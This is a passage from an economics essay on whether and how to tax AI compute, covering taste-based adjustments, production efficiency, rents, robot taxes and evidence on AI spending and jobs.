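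A taste adjustment to a compute levy would therefore have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If high earners have a stronger taste for AI products, a government has a reason to tax those products even if they are safe, including products built on small models that the levy would exempt. A general tax on AI sales would serve that purpose better than a surcharge on frontier training, and the levy could stay equal to marginal damage.

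In an extreme case, the best tax on a harmful good could become a subsidy. Cremer, Gahvari and Ladoux pointed this out in 1998, according to Craig and colleagues. With the figures in the table, this would happen if the taste elasticity were below about −3.1 for a good that does 40 cents of damage, or below about −0.8 for one that does 10 cents.

### How much tastes matter for carbon

Craig and colleagues applied their method to petrol, electricity, natural gas and heating fuel in the United States. They used data on 46,918 households from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys, the government's record of household spending, for 2019 to 2023. The poorest households spent about 11 percent of their budgets on these fuels and the richest about 5 percent, so a carbon tax would be regressive.

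To separate income effects from tastes, they ran an online survey of 1,448 Americans aged 25 to 54. They asked people how much they spent on fuels and other categories, and how they would divide a permanent increase of $1,000 a year in household income. From the answers, they estimated how much fuel spending rises when the same household gets richer. They subtracted this from the difference in fuel spending between richer and poorer households to get the part due to tastes.

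Fuel spending rose with income across households almost exactly as people said their own spending would rise, which left very little difference to attribute to different tastes. Poor households spend more of their budgets on fuel mainly because they are poor, and with more money they would probably spend much as richer households do.

Craig and colleagues assumed damage of $200 per ton of carbon dioxide and 2 kilograms of emissions per dollar of fuel spending, which makes the Pigouvian rate 40 cents per dollar. The best single rate was 0.2 cents lower. The difference is small partly because the taste differences partly cancel. The taste elasticity was positive below about $52,000 of income, negative from there to about $160,000, and positive again above that. If the government could charge people differently by income, the best rate would be about 38.5 cents for households near $100,000 and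 43 cents for those near $250,000. The single rate stayed very close to 40 cents even when they assumed that people change their work much more readily and their fuel use much less readily.

The result depends on what people said they would do. After Craig and colleagues dropped respondents who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, the rest reported current spending very close to the government's figures. This shows that people know what they spend now, but it doesn't establish that they can predict what they would spend on a higher income. Someone who imagines an extra $1,000 may picture a few more trips in the same car, while a household that stays richer for decades may buy a bigger house and heat it. If so, the answers understate the income effect, and too much of the gap is attributed to taste. Still, $1,000 is about the size of a small tax cut, and most people have some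 experience of spending one.

People with the same income also differ in how much of a taxed good they use. If one household on $60,000 heats an old farmhouse and another rents a small flat, an income tax cut based on average spending leaves the first worse off and the second better off, so Kaplow's result that everyone gains no longer holds. Craig and colleagues find that these differences bring the best single rate even closer to marginal damage, assuming the government does not, on average, favour heavy users over light users with the same income. If high earners like the good more and the tax is above damage, the reform encourages work most among people whose spending on the good rises least with income. They spend little of their extra earnings on it, so the treasury collects less of the tax than it would if everyone with the same income spent the average amount on the good.

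### Why soda gives a different answer

Tastes can matter much more than they did for the carbon tax, which they changed by about half a percent. Lockwood and Taubinsky (2017), in *Regressive Sin Taxes*, studied taxes on sugary drinks, which poorer Americans drink much more of. If they drink more because their incomes are lower, the income tax can make up for the regressivity, and the best soda tax is slightly above the Pigouvian level. If they drink more because their tastes differ, the income tax can't do this efficiently. In that case, the estimated best tax fell by about half when the study assumed that drinkers respond only weakly to price. There is no obvious reason to expect the effect on an AI levy to be closer to the carbon result than to the soda result.

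Redistribution can also be a reason to raise a tax. In the later version of this work, *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) found that a government that cares more about equality may want a higher soda tax if poorer drinkers respond more to the price or underestimate the harm to themselves by more. They estimated the best national tax at 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. This argument does not carry over to catastrophic risk, because giving up an AI subscription lowers the risk very slightly for everyone, while giving up soda mainly protects the drinker's own health. A poor person therefore gains no more from giving up a subscription than from a rich person doing so.

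Lockwood and Taubinsky also find that a tax people overlook works almost as if all differences in purchases were differences in taste. This finding may matter more for a compute levy, which would be hidden in the prices of AI products. Kaplow's proof assumes that people considering a better job take into account the extra levy they would pay if they took it, but few people would think of it. The lower earner might notice that her income tax cut would grow by $160 but overlook the $160 of extra levy, and so be more willing to take the better job even if everyone's tastes were the same. For soda, this lowers the best tax rate, because poor people buy more soda. For AI, it would raise the rate if high earners spend more dollars on AI. But the same reasoning would justify a hidden tax on flights or restaurant meals, so it is a weak reason to overcharge for compute in particular.

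### What is known about spending on AI

Repeating the carbon study for AI would require data on how much households at each income level spend on AI, how a household's spending on AI changes when its own income changes, and how purchases respond to price. Published figures cover only some of this.

Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), which uses payments by the bank's own customers, found that about 3 percent of households paid for AI services in early 2026, typically $20 a month. The share was highest among households earning more than $125,000, but median spending grew fastest among those earning between $75,000 and $125,000, at more than double the rate of the richer group. Card data from another bank, PNC, are fairly similar, with about 2 percent of American households paying for such tools, many of them upper-income, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending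 money on AI subscriptions*. The Bank of America Institute's September report, *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026), is less useful here because it groups AI with magazines and audiobooks and splits the spending by age but not by income.

The best data on income measure AI use. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. By the end of 2024, 13.3 percent of low-income, 14.3 percent of middle-income and 20.3 percent of high-income households had tried ChatGPT. The gap between the high- and low-income groups grew over the year from 4.9 to 7 percentage points, which they describe as a widening divide. But the taste elasticity depends on proportional differences, and the ratio between the two groups fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. The figures also leave out phones and count a household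 that tried ChatGPT once for free the same as one that pays $100 a month.

This evidence shows that richer households use and buy more AI, but not why. Two findings from Blank and colleagues hint that tastes or circumstances play some part. First, use was higher than expected in the lowest income groups, probably because they include many students and recent graduates. Many of these people will later earn a lot, and their heavy use of AI while they have little money is what we would expect if future high earners had a stronger taste for it. Second, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, high-income households spent 11.2 percent of their browsing time on sites that did much the same things as ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent for low-income households. That difference is small, and income may have caused some of it.

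To settle this, a survey would have to ask what people would buy if they earned more in the kind of job that pays more, rather than just copy the $1,000 question. A raise often comes with a different job, and a new job in software may lead someone to pay for a coding assistant they would never have bought with a gift. The Bank of America Institute suggests that people in well-paid industries such as information and finance may use AI more at home because they come across it at work. A bank could also track the AI subscriptions of customers whose pay rises, which would avoid relying on hypothetical answers.

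The problem of mixed tastes is much worse for AI than for fuel because so few households pay for AI. If 3 percent of households at some income spend $240 a year and the rest spend nothing, the average is $7.20. A 10 percent levy would cost each subscriber $24, but a tax cut based on average spending would give every household only 72 cents. Subscribers would be about $23 worse off and everyone else slightly better off, before counting the lower risk. These sums are small, but they show that an income tax cut can compensate an income group on average while leaving the people who pay the levy almost uncompensated.

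Subscriptions are also only part of household spending on AI. Many workplaces and universities pay for it too (Michigan Public, 2026), and households pay for this indirectly, for example when an insurer uses AI to process claims and includes the cost in its premiums. An economist would need to know how much AI goes into everything people buy. If firms come to use it in nearly all goods and services, spending on AI will roughly follow total spending, and taste differences will probably matter less.

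There is even less evidence on how use responds to price. Anthropic (2025) compared the tasks that customers, mainly businesses and developers, run on its models through its programming interface. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 percent more had 0.29 percent less use. Anthropic calls this result preliminary, and it comes from comparing different tasks at one time, not the same task before and after a price change. If households responded as weakly, the best tax in the 40-cent illustration would be about 54 cents instead of 44. An economist who knew the taste elasticity could therefore still set the rate several cents too high or too low.

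### Charging people according to their income

A government might charge people different amounts for the same harm depending on their income. In *Pigouvian Income Taxation*, Ahlvik, Liski and Mäkimattila (2024) consider a government that can see how much people earn and whether they pollute, but not how hard it would be for them to stop. They find that the best charge generally varies with income. It can rise or fall as people get richer, and it can be above or below marginal damage. A government could set different rates directly, make the charge partly deductible from taxable income or cover it through social programmes. France has similarly offered a larger subsidy for electric cars to drivers with low incomes, and California has planned electricity charges that depend on income.

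Ahlvik and colleagues used Finnish data and found that the best adjustment went in opposite directions for two goods. People with lower incomes were more likely to buy a polluting car, so the best charge was below marginal damage, and making it rise with income would have improved welfare. Richer households used more electricity, so the best charge was above marginal damage, and welfare would have improved if it fell with income. In their main model, however, having more money does not change how hard people find it to pollute less, so the whole difference between rich and poor counts as taste. Craig and colleagues tested that assumption for American fuel and found it mostly wrong, so the Finnish adjustments may be too large.

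The model can also account for a government that considers it unfair for some people to pay much more than others, whatever their incomes, and this lowers the charge. Under a compute levy, those who pay much more might be illustrators or translators who cannot work without AI tools and have no cheaper substitute.

Charges that depend on income work only if buyers can't resell what they buy. If high earners paid more for petrol, they could get a neighbour with a lower income to buy it for them. Such charges are easier to apply to AI because a buyer uses up tokens as the model runs and cannot resell them, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on AI prices, points out. People could still share an account, but a government could give low-income subscribers a tax credit without creating much of a resale market.

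A levy on training compute cannot vary in this way. The developer owes it during training, before anyone has bought access to the model. The same model may later serve a student on a free plan and an investment bank, and no operation in the training run can be assigned to either. Each run can therefore have only one rate, and any adjustment for taste would have to be averaged over everyone who ends up paying. A legislature that wanted to treat customers differently would have to do so when they buy AI products or file their taxes. The developer could still pay the full marginal damage of every operation, and the tax office, which already has people's income records, could decide who gets some of the money back.

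## The case against taxing an input to production

The two positions described so far differ only on the rate of a compute tax. Some economists would not tax compute at all, because companies buy it to make other things. They base this objection on a theorem about efficient production.

In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) considered a government that has to raise and redistribute money by taxing goods and work, because it can't charge each person a fixed sum based on what they could earn. They proved that, under certain conditions, this government should keep production efficient however much it wants to redistribute. Production is efficient when the economy can't make more of one thing without making less of another or using more inputs. The result was surprising because economists already knew that adding a second distortion to an economy sometimes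 helps. A tax on sales from one company to another makes production less efficient, so under those conditions the best rate for it is zero.

### A translation agency and its supplier

Suppose an agency translates product manuals in batches of 100. For each manual, it can pay a translator or buy a machine translation from a compute company for $10, which is what it costs the company to produce. The cost of using a translator rises evenly from almost nothing for the easiest manual to $20 for the hardest. The agency gives the 50 easiest manuals to translators, at an average of $5 each, and buys machine translations of the rest. A batch costs the agency $750, and competition keeps its price at $7.50 a manual.

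Now the government taxes machine translations at $4 each. Each now costs the agency $14, so it gives another 20 manuals to translators. Translating these by hand costs an average of $12 each, when the compute company could have done them for $10, so the tax wastes $40 per batch. The price of a manual rises to $9.10. Buyers pay $160 more per batch, but the treasury collects only $120, from the 30 machine translations that remain.

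The government could instead tax finished manuals at $1.60 each. Buyers would pay the same $9.10, the agency would go back to the cheapest method and the treasury would collect $160. The extra $40 could go to poor buyers, translators or anyone else, so the tax on finished manuals is better whatever welfare weights a policy-maker uses. Diamond and Mirrlees explain their result in the same way. If companies make no profits, a tax on an input has to raise the prices of final goods, so a government can collect the money by taxing those goods directly and avoid the waste.

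The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, under the best possible taxes, the economy still produced less than it could. The government could then slightly cut the price of something that households buy but never sell, such as electricity. The unused capacity would cover the small change in what people buy. Some people would gain and nobody would lose, so the original taxes were not the best possible. Unlike Kaplow's proof, this one doesn't assume weak separability or equal tastes. A stronger taste for AI among rich people could therefore justify a tax on AI products, but not on compute.

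The proof also needs other conditions. The government must be able to tax every final good and everything households sell to companies, including each kind of work at its own rate. Companies must be too small to influence prices, and any profits they make must be fully taxed. Production must not harm consumers directly. The condition on work matters even in the small example, because the input tax sends 20 more manuals to translators and may raise their pay. A government that can't tax translators and programmers at different rates may value that effect, which is the basis of the fourth position.

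Many governments already follow the theorem when they tax sales, as Murty (2018) notes in *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world*. Under a value-added tax, a company reclaims the tax it paid on its inputs, so the tax falls only on the final sale.

### How critics apply the theorem to compute

Albrecht compares compute to the machine translations in this example, but on a much larger scale. Drug companies, weather services and accounting firms all use it, so taxing it makes everything they produce more expensive. He would rather tax what people consume and redistribute the proceeds. With a broad consumption tax, the government also doesn't have to define compute, since the tax applies to the final sale whether a person or a machine did the work. The Cato Institute (2026) has taken up his argument.

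Albrecht adds that the tax would compound through the supply chain, as he thinks tariffs on car parts do. In the translation example, however, a 40 percent tax on machine translations raises the price of a manual by only about 21 percent, because people do some of the work. A tax compounds if the government charges it again at each stage, or if each company adds a percentage margin on top. A developer would owe a training levy only once, so the levy could compound only through these margins.

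The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a looser version of the case in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects American productivity to grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3 percent in many years of the 1960s. ITIF argues that more expensive AI would make it harder to return to the 1960s rate, and that small firms would be the most likely to delay adopting AI. It objects equally to taxing data centres and to taxing consumers who buy AI products. The theorem supports only the first objection, since a tax on consumers leaves companies free to use AI wherever it is the cheapest method.

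Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give the fullest treatment in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The two disclose this in *Future tax policy* (2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.) They begin with the worry that AI could destroy wage tax revenue. In their model, if people earn about half a percent less when a wage tax cuts the share they keep by 1 percent, wage taxes can collect at most 50 percent of output when workers earn two-thirds of it, but less than 10 percent when workers earn a tenth. American governments now collect about 25 percent. ITIF considers such a collapse very unlikely. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in one year for tax revenue to decline, whereas it has fallen by about a tenth of a percent a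 year over the past 73 years.

Korinek and Lockwood consider two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that the government should then rely mainly on taxing consumption, which takes the same share from people whether they spend now or later. A tax on the ordinary return to capital is worse because it penalizes people who wait to spend. If someone invests $1,000 at 5 percent for 30 years, a 40 percent tax on each year's return cuts what they can eventually buy by about 44 percent, while someone who spends the $1,000 today pays none of this tax.

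AI hardware is capital that companies can build more of, so Korinek and Lockwood group compute taxes with other taxes on capital. They contrast compute taxes with taxes on final use. The government can tax a household's $20-a-month chatbot subscription like any other purchase, but an accounting firm should pay no tax on the same subscription, because its customers will pay tax on the accounts. They recommend exempting AI development from compute taxes, which would exempt the activity that a levy on frontier training is meant to tax.

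The second stage begins when AI systems absorb a growing share of output themselves, or when the few people who own them are so rich that they reinvest nearly everything. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital, including their compute. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of this capital each year, the rate at which economists commonly assume people discount the future. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. Under another set of standard assumptions, the best rate is about 11 percent. None of these figures depends on how dangerous the systems are.

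In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) doubts that the second stage would leave much room for tax policy. If people had lost control of the AI systems, it is unclear why the systems would let anyone tax them. If people were still in control, Weinzierl thinks they could tax capital without much worry, because slower growth would matter little in a world of abundance and taxing the owners would make the economic system more legitimate.

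Opponents of a compute tax, such as Reason Foundation in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, cite Korinek and Lockwood's two stages as a reason not to have one today. That is a fair use of their paper against a tax meant to raise revenue. But Korinek and Lockwood state in their first footnote that they do not analyse taxes meant to steer behaviour, and they name existential risk from AI among the externalities they leave out. They also list taxing harmful externalities among the standard lessons of tax theory. Their paper therefore gives no reason to reject a corrective levy. Albrecht accepts corrective taxes in principle but fears that people will assert whatever externality suits them. The theorem can't settle that doubt, which is about the evidence for harm and for any offsetting benefits.

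### When the input does harm

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that producers do not harm consumers. Suppose that each machine translation does $4 of harm to outsiders. Its full cost is $14, so the agency should use it only for manuals that would cost more than $14 by hand. Without a tax, it uses machines for 20 manuals too many. The $4 tax that wasted $40 before now corrects this. The agency still spends $40 more on the work, but outsiders suffer $80 less harm. A tax of $1.60 on finished manuals would be a poor substitute, because the agency would still use machines for half of them.

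The government can help poor buyers without halving the $4 charge. Halving it would lower the price of a manual from $9.10 to $8.40, but so would keeping the full charge and subsidizing finished manuals by 70 cents each. The subsidy would leave the treasury with $30 less per batch than halving the charge would, but the harm would be $40 lower, so the subsidy is $10 better. The theorem's logic therefore supports a levy at marginal damage with no distributional adjustment, which puts the critics of compute taxes close to Kaplow's position.

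Cremer and Gahvari's *Second-best taxation of emissions and polluting goods* (2001) studies companies that can produce more cleanly at a higher cost. If pollution doesn't affect how people choose between other things, the best emissions tax equals marginal damage for every company, and taxes on goods need no correction for pollution. If it does affect those choices, the emissions tax needs an extra term. The condition that pollution leaves those choices unaffected is close to one of Stiglitz's, which catastrophic risk probably meets. Their *Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes* (2002) adds that redistribution has no bearing on the production side as long as the government can freely tax the consumption side.

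Eskeland, in *Externalities and production efficiency* (2000), written for the World Bank, similarly concluded that a single emissions tax should apply to households, companies and government agencies, whether rich or poor. The model assumes that everyone has equal access to ways of polluting less. Under such a tax, the finance minister doesn't need to know who pollutes, and the environment minister doesn't need to know which goods are best to tax for revenue.

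The studies of harmful inputs that Murty surveys also recommend "purely Pigouvian" taxes on those inputs. Murty notes that a value-added tax refunds the tax companies paid on their inputs, but if it also refunded the charge for harm, they would have no reason to use less of the harmful input. A legislature that adopted a compute levy would have to keep it out of the refund system.

### Untaxed rents and other gaps

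Diamond and Mirrlees call their assumption that companies make no profits "critical", and the AI industry is unlikely to satisfy it. A developer with few rivals, a dominant chip maker or the owner of a unique dataset may earn rents, which are returns above those needed to justify an investment. Governments tax these rents only partly. If the owners are rich and no other tax can reach the untaxed rents, a tax on an input may be justified even if it makes production somewhat less efficient. A levy on compute, for example, could reduce demand for it and so lower the price that owners of scarce data-centre sites can charge.

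Other taxes can reach some of this money. In *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026) model two companies much like the agency and its supplier, except that the supplier makes a profit. The best tax on sales between them is still zero. Instead, the government taxes consumption and subsidizes wages by an offsetting amount. Suppose that goods worth $20 cost $25 after tax, and that an hour of work worth $20 to an employer pays $25 after the subsidy. A worker can buy as much with an hour's pay as before, but an owner with $25 of profit can buy only $20 worth of goods. Together, the two policies take a fifth of the profit without discouraging work. However, the households in this model are identical, and the owners spend all their profits. A founder who keeps reinvesting could put off the tax for decades.

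Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily wherever a government can identify them, but they don't estimate how large AI rents are. Rents are also hard to distinguish from rewards for taking risks. A successful developer's profits may look like pure rent, but investors also backed developers that failed. If the government took most of the winners' profits without sharing the losers' losses, fewer people would invest. When a government can't separate rents from ordinary returns and can't tax consumption enough, Korinek and Lockwood find that it should tax both. The tax rate should be higher if rents are a larger share of income or if fewer people own them. This weakens the claim that a government should never tax AI capital.

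Capturing developers' rents is a poor reason to raise a levy on training. Two developers might each train a model the size of Grok 4, and one model might earn $5 billion more than it cost while the other loses money. A surcharge on training would cost both developers the same. A third developer might earn a fortune from a small model and pay nothing. A tax on profits would distinguish between the three, even if it measured rents badly.

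Market power can also be a reason for a lower levy. If the compute company charged $13 for a machine translation that costs it $10, the agency would already use fewer of them, and a $1 charge would raise the price to the full cost of $14. Similarly, if 25 cents of every dollar that developers spend on compute were profit margin for chip makers and cloud companies, that margin would exceed the 20 cents of harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP in the earlier invented example. On these figures, developers would train too little even without a levy. In *Imperfect Competition and the Taxation of Intermediate Goods*, Myles (1989) emphasizes that the right tax on inputs under imperfect competition depends on how companies produce and on whether their costs fall with size, so no simple deduction will be right for every market. High chip margins also affect weather forecasters and hospitals, which makes competition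 policy a better remedy than a discount for frontier training. But if governments leave the margins alone, a small levy could do more harm than good, while a levy on a much larger risk would need only a proportionally small reduction.

Existing taxes aren't neutral between workers and machines either. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out that American companies pay less total tax if they replace workers with machines, partly because they avoid payroll taxes. A payroll tax alone doesn't make production inefficient, because the people who built the machines paid tax on their wages too. But Korinek and Lockwood note that generous write-offs for equipment, combined with interest deductions, can turn the tax on an investment into a subsidy. A compute tax could cancel that subsidy for AI hardware, but repealing the subsidy would remove it for all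 equipment and leave the levy to deal with risk.

Some final uses of AI, such as free chatbots, also escape tax because they have no price. Diamond and Mirrlees discuss a similar problem with subsistence farms, whose sales to households a government can hardly tax. They suggest treating the farms as households and taxing what the farms buy. By analogy, a government that wants to tax free chatbots for revenue could tax the compute that runs them. But this would be a charge on answering users' questions, and it would not justify a higher charge on training.

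Finally, the government has to know how much of the harmful input a company uses. Diamond and Mirrlees warned, in a passage quoted in *Optimal Tax with Costly Admin*, that their theory is harder to apply directly because it leaves out the limits of administration. In their 2002 paper, Cremer and Gahvari assume that companies report their own emissions and that inspections cost money. Catching every false report isn't worth the expense, so the effective charge, including expected fines, should be somewhat below marginal damage, and taxes on the companies' products should make up part of the difference. This would lower the levy because of enforcement costs, not fairness. The reduction would probably be small, because only a few companies train frontier models and an audit would cost little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

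## The case for adjusting the levy because AI changes wages

In the translation example, the tax on machine translations could raise translators' pay by sending them more work. The theorems behind the earlier positions leave out this effect because Diamond and Mirrlees let the government tax each kind of work at its own rate, and Atkinson and Stiglitz assumed that relative wages are fixed.

An actual income tax charges a translator and a programmer the same if they earn the same, and new technology often changes their relative wages. Naito (1999), in *Re-examination of uniform commodity taxes under a non-linear income tax system*, showed that both theorems can then fail. Taxing some goods more than others, or making public production less efficient, can leave everyone better off even if the government already has a flexible income tax.

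### How a tax on machines can help the income tax

Suppose a translator earns $25 an hour and works 1,600 hours a year, for $40,000, while a programmer earns $100 an hour and works 2,000 hours, for $200,000. The government wants to tax the programmer and pay a benefit to people who earn $40,000. But the programmer could work only 400 hours, earn $40,000, and collect the benefit. If the benefit is too generous, programmers will do this, and the government will lose the taxes that pay for it.

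Now suppose that a tax on AI raises the translator's hourly pay by 1 percent and lowers the programmer's by 1 percent. The translator earns $40,400, and the programmer would have to work 408 hours to match that. Working part-time has become slightly less attractive for the programmer, so the government can be slightly more generous to translators before programmers cut their hours. The government gains only because the tax narrows the relative gap between the two wages. If both wages had changed by the same percentage, the programmer would still need only 400 hours to match the translator's earnings.

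A small tax does this with little waste. A $1 tax on machine translations moves five manuals per batch to human translators and wastes $2.50, a sixteenth of the $40 wasted by the $4 tax. So some tax is worthwhile on a technology that widens the wage gap, and some subsidy is worthwhile for one that narrows it.

The argument depends on people being able to vary how much they work. As Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Emmanuel Saez showed in 2004 that production should stay efficient if people choose their occupation but not their hours. When every programmer works full-time, the government can tell people's occupations from their incomes, so it can set a separate income tax rate for each occupation. A programmer could then get the translator's benefit only by becoming a translator. Saez's assumption fits the long run better than the short run, because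 people can change their hours next month but may need years to change careers.

### How large the tax should be

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, turned Naito's argument into a formula that economists can fill in with data. They imagine a small rise in a tax on robots, paired with income tax changes that keep the people at each point in the wage distribution as well off as before. Since this leaves the distribution of wellbeing unchanged, welfare weights drop out, and what remains is whether the treasury ends up with more money. At the best rate, a further rise would bring in nothing extra. That rate is

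t = ∫ τ(z) × [x(z) ÷ R] × [εH(z) ÷ (1 + εM(z))] × g(z) dz

Here z is a position in the wage distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and the integral adds up over the whole distribution. Each worker at z earns x(z) and pays tax at a rate of τ(z) on the last dollar earned. R is spending on robots per worker. The two ε terms measure how much more people work when their pay rises by 1 percent. εM includes the effect of being richer, which makes people want more free time, and εH leaves it out. g(z) is the percentage by which the wage gap around z widens when the number of robots rises by 1 percent.

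The rate is zero if robots change all wages in the same proportion. Like the adjustment for tastes, it is also zero without an income tax. The rate depends on the ratio of earnings to robot spending because the rate on each dollar of robots has to reflect that dollar's effect on everybody's wages.

To estimate g, Costinot and Werning used a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared parts of the United States that adopted more or fewer industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the study found one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. A 10 percent rise in the number of robots would widen a 20 percent gap between neighbouring tenths of the pay distribution to only about 20.01 percent. But Americans earned 245 times as much as companies spent on robots, so even this small effect supports a noticeable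 tax.

Costinot and Werning's main estimate of the best robot tax is 4.28 percent of a robot's value, and their other assumptions give 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The usually quoted range, 1 to 3.7 percent, comes from an earlier draft, Costinot and Werning (2019), where the best tax depends on how much more people work when their pay rises by 1 percent. It is 1 percent if they work 0.1 percent more, 2.7 percent if they work 0.3 percent more, and 3.7 percent if they work 0.5 percent more. All of these rates are modest, and Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

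The same method gave a tax of only 0.07 percent on Chinese imports. On average, these imports affected wage gaps about as much as robots did, but Americans spent much more on them, about 3.8 percent of their earnings, so the effect per dollar was much smaller. Companies already spend heavily on AI, so its wage effect per dollar may also be smaller.

Costinot and Werning also simulated governments that cared about equality to different degrees. If the government could redesign the income tax, the best tax on machines ranged from zero, for a government that didn't care about equality, to 5.43 percent, for one that cared only about the poorest. If the income tax was fixed at 27 percent, the best policy ranged from an 11 percent subsidy on machines to a 126 percent tax. But even these large taxes and subsidies did far less good than changing the income tax. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel,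 2023) similarly found that most of the possible gain comes from the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

### Why the tax may fade

Costinot and Werning constructed a simple economy in which the optimal tax on robots falls as they spread, even though robots always increase inequality in it. A corrective tax is based on the effect of one more robot, not the combined effect of all of them. As robots get cheaper in this economy, relative wages respond less to their price. Companies also spend more on robots, so the effect on wages per dollar spent is smaller. This result comes from one model, and AI might behave differently.

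Rebelo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and can't switch later, but can vary their hours. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. In the 2020 revision, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that. The tax is zero once the workers who chose their careers before the policy began have retired.

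The tax helps older routine workers without affecting anyone's choice of career, since they have already chosen. Helping future routine workers as generously would discourage young people from learning other skills. But the plan is hard to keep to, because each new government would find workers who could no longer switch and would be tempted to tax robots again to help them. An earlier study by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, which Rebelo and colleagues discuss, left out both the choice of skills and technical progress, and found that the best tax on equipment rises over time instead.

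Other models don't support a large tax either. Thuemmel (2018) found that the best American robot tax is positive but does only a little good, and becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. The 2023 version of the study found instead that the best policy subsidizes robots while they are expensive and taxes them only once they are cheap. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto) found that the best long-run rate is zero, because the tax discourages too much investment.

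### Layoffs and lost customers

In all these models, the government taxes robots because it cares about inequality or already taxes income to reduce it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue for a tax that would be justified even if nobody cared about inequality. Workers are also customers, so sales fall when a company replaces its staff with AI. The company keeps all the savings on wages, but most of the lost sales would have gone to its competitors.

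Suppose ten companies sell similar products. Each task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. People who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their lost pay from new work or benefits, and they would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. The company that automates it loses only $3.50, and its nine competitors lose the other $31.50.

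Fitting AI into a task also costs between $0 for the easiest and $100 for the hardest. Each company automates a task if that cost is below $66.50, so it automates 66.5 percent of its tasks. If the ten companies could make a binding agreement to maximize their joint profits, they would stop at 35 percent. A non-binding promise to stop there wouldn't last, because each company earns more by automating beyond 35 percent, regardless of what the others do. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would reduce automation to 35 percent.

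Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that taxes on capital income and a universal basic income don't change the decision to automate, while retraining and giving workers shares in the company reduce the problem without eliminating it. More competition makes the problem worse because each company bears a smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales, so it wouldn't need to be taxed.

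The two arguments imply taxes of very different sizes. The tax in this example is slightly more than the $30 price of doing the task with AI, whereas the robot models mostly give rates below 7 percent. A tax to narrow wage gaps is also a distributional adjustment, while lost sales, if they are a true externality, are part of the marginal damage from automating a task.

But much of the lost revenue may not be a loss to society. In the basic model, the industry produces as much as before and its prices fall, so customers pay less for the same goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits but not this gain to customers. They also assume at first that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, although they report that some over-automation remains when they relax this assumption. The effect disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. The argument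 is therefore strongest for a sudden wave of layoffs in a country with weak unemployment benefits, and much weaker once people have found new jobs that pay as well.

### What is known about AI and jobs

Some companies already say they are replacing staff with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report more than 100,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2025, over half of them attributed mainly to AI. They also cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. These explanations are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, since an executive who hired too many people would probably rather credit AI than admit the mistake.

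Studies from 2026 offer mixed evidence on whether AI is reducing employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the decline.

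Even with the Stanford result, a legislator can't tell whether to tax AI or subsidize it. Costinot and Werning's formula requires the effect on wages at each level of income, and these studies mostly measure jobs. A young programmer who can't find work may be poor this year but would have become a high earner. The formula gives a subsidy if AI mainly lowers the pay of programmers and other well-paid office workers, which narrows the gap between them and lower-paid workers such as cleaners, and a tax if AI mainly replaces call-centre staff and makes senior engineers more productive, which widens the gap.

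The case for adjusting the levy also depends on the age of the workers affected. In the model of Rebelo and colleagues, the reason to tax robots is that older workers can't switch careers. If AI mostly reduces hiring of people in their early twenties, there is less reason for the tax, because more of them can still choose another career. Someone who has just finished a degree in translation falls between these two groups, having already put four years into preparing for one career. However, Rebelo and colleagues argue in a VoxEU article that automation may now be fast enough to destroy jobs that older people already hold, whereas in many earlier transitions their children had to adapt.

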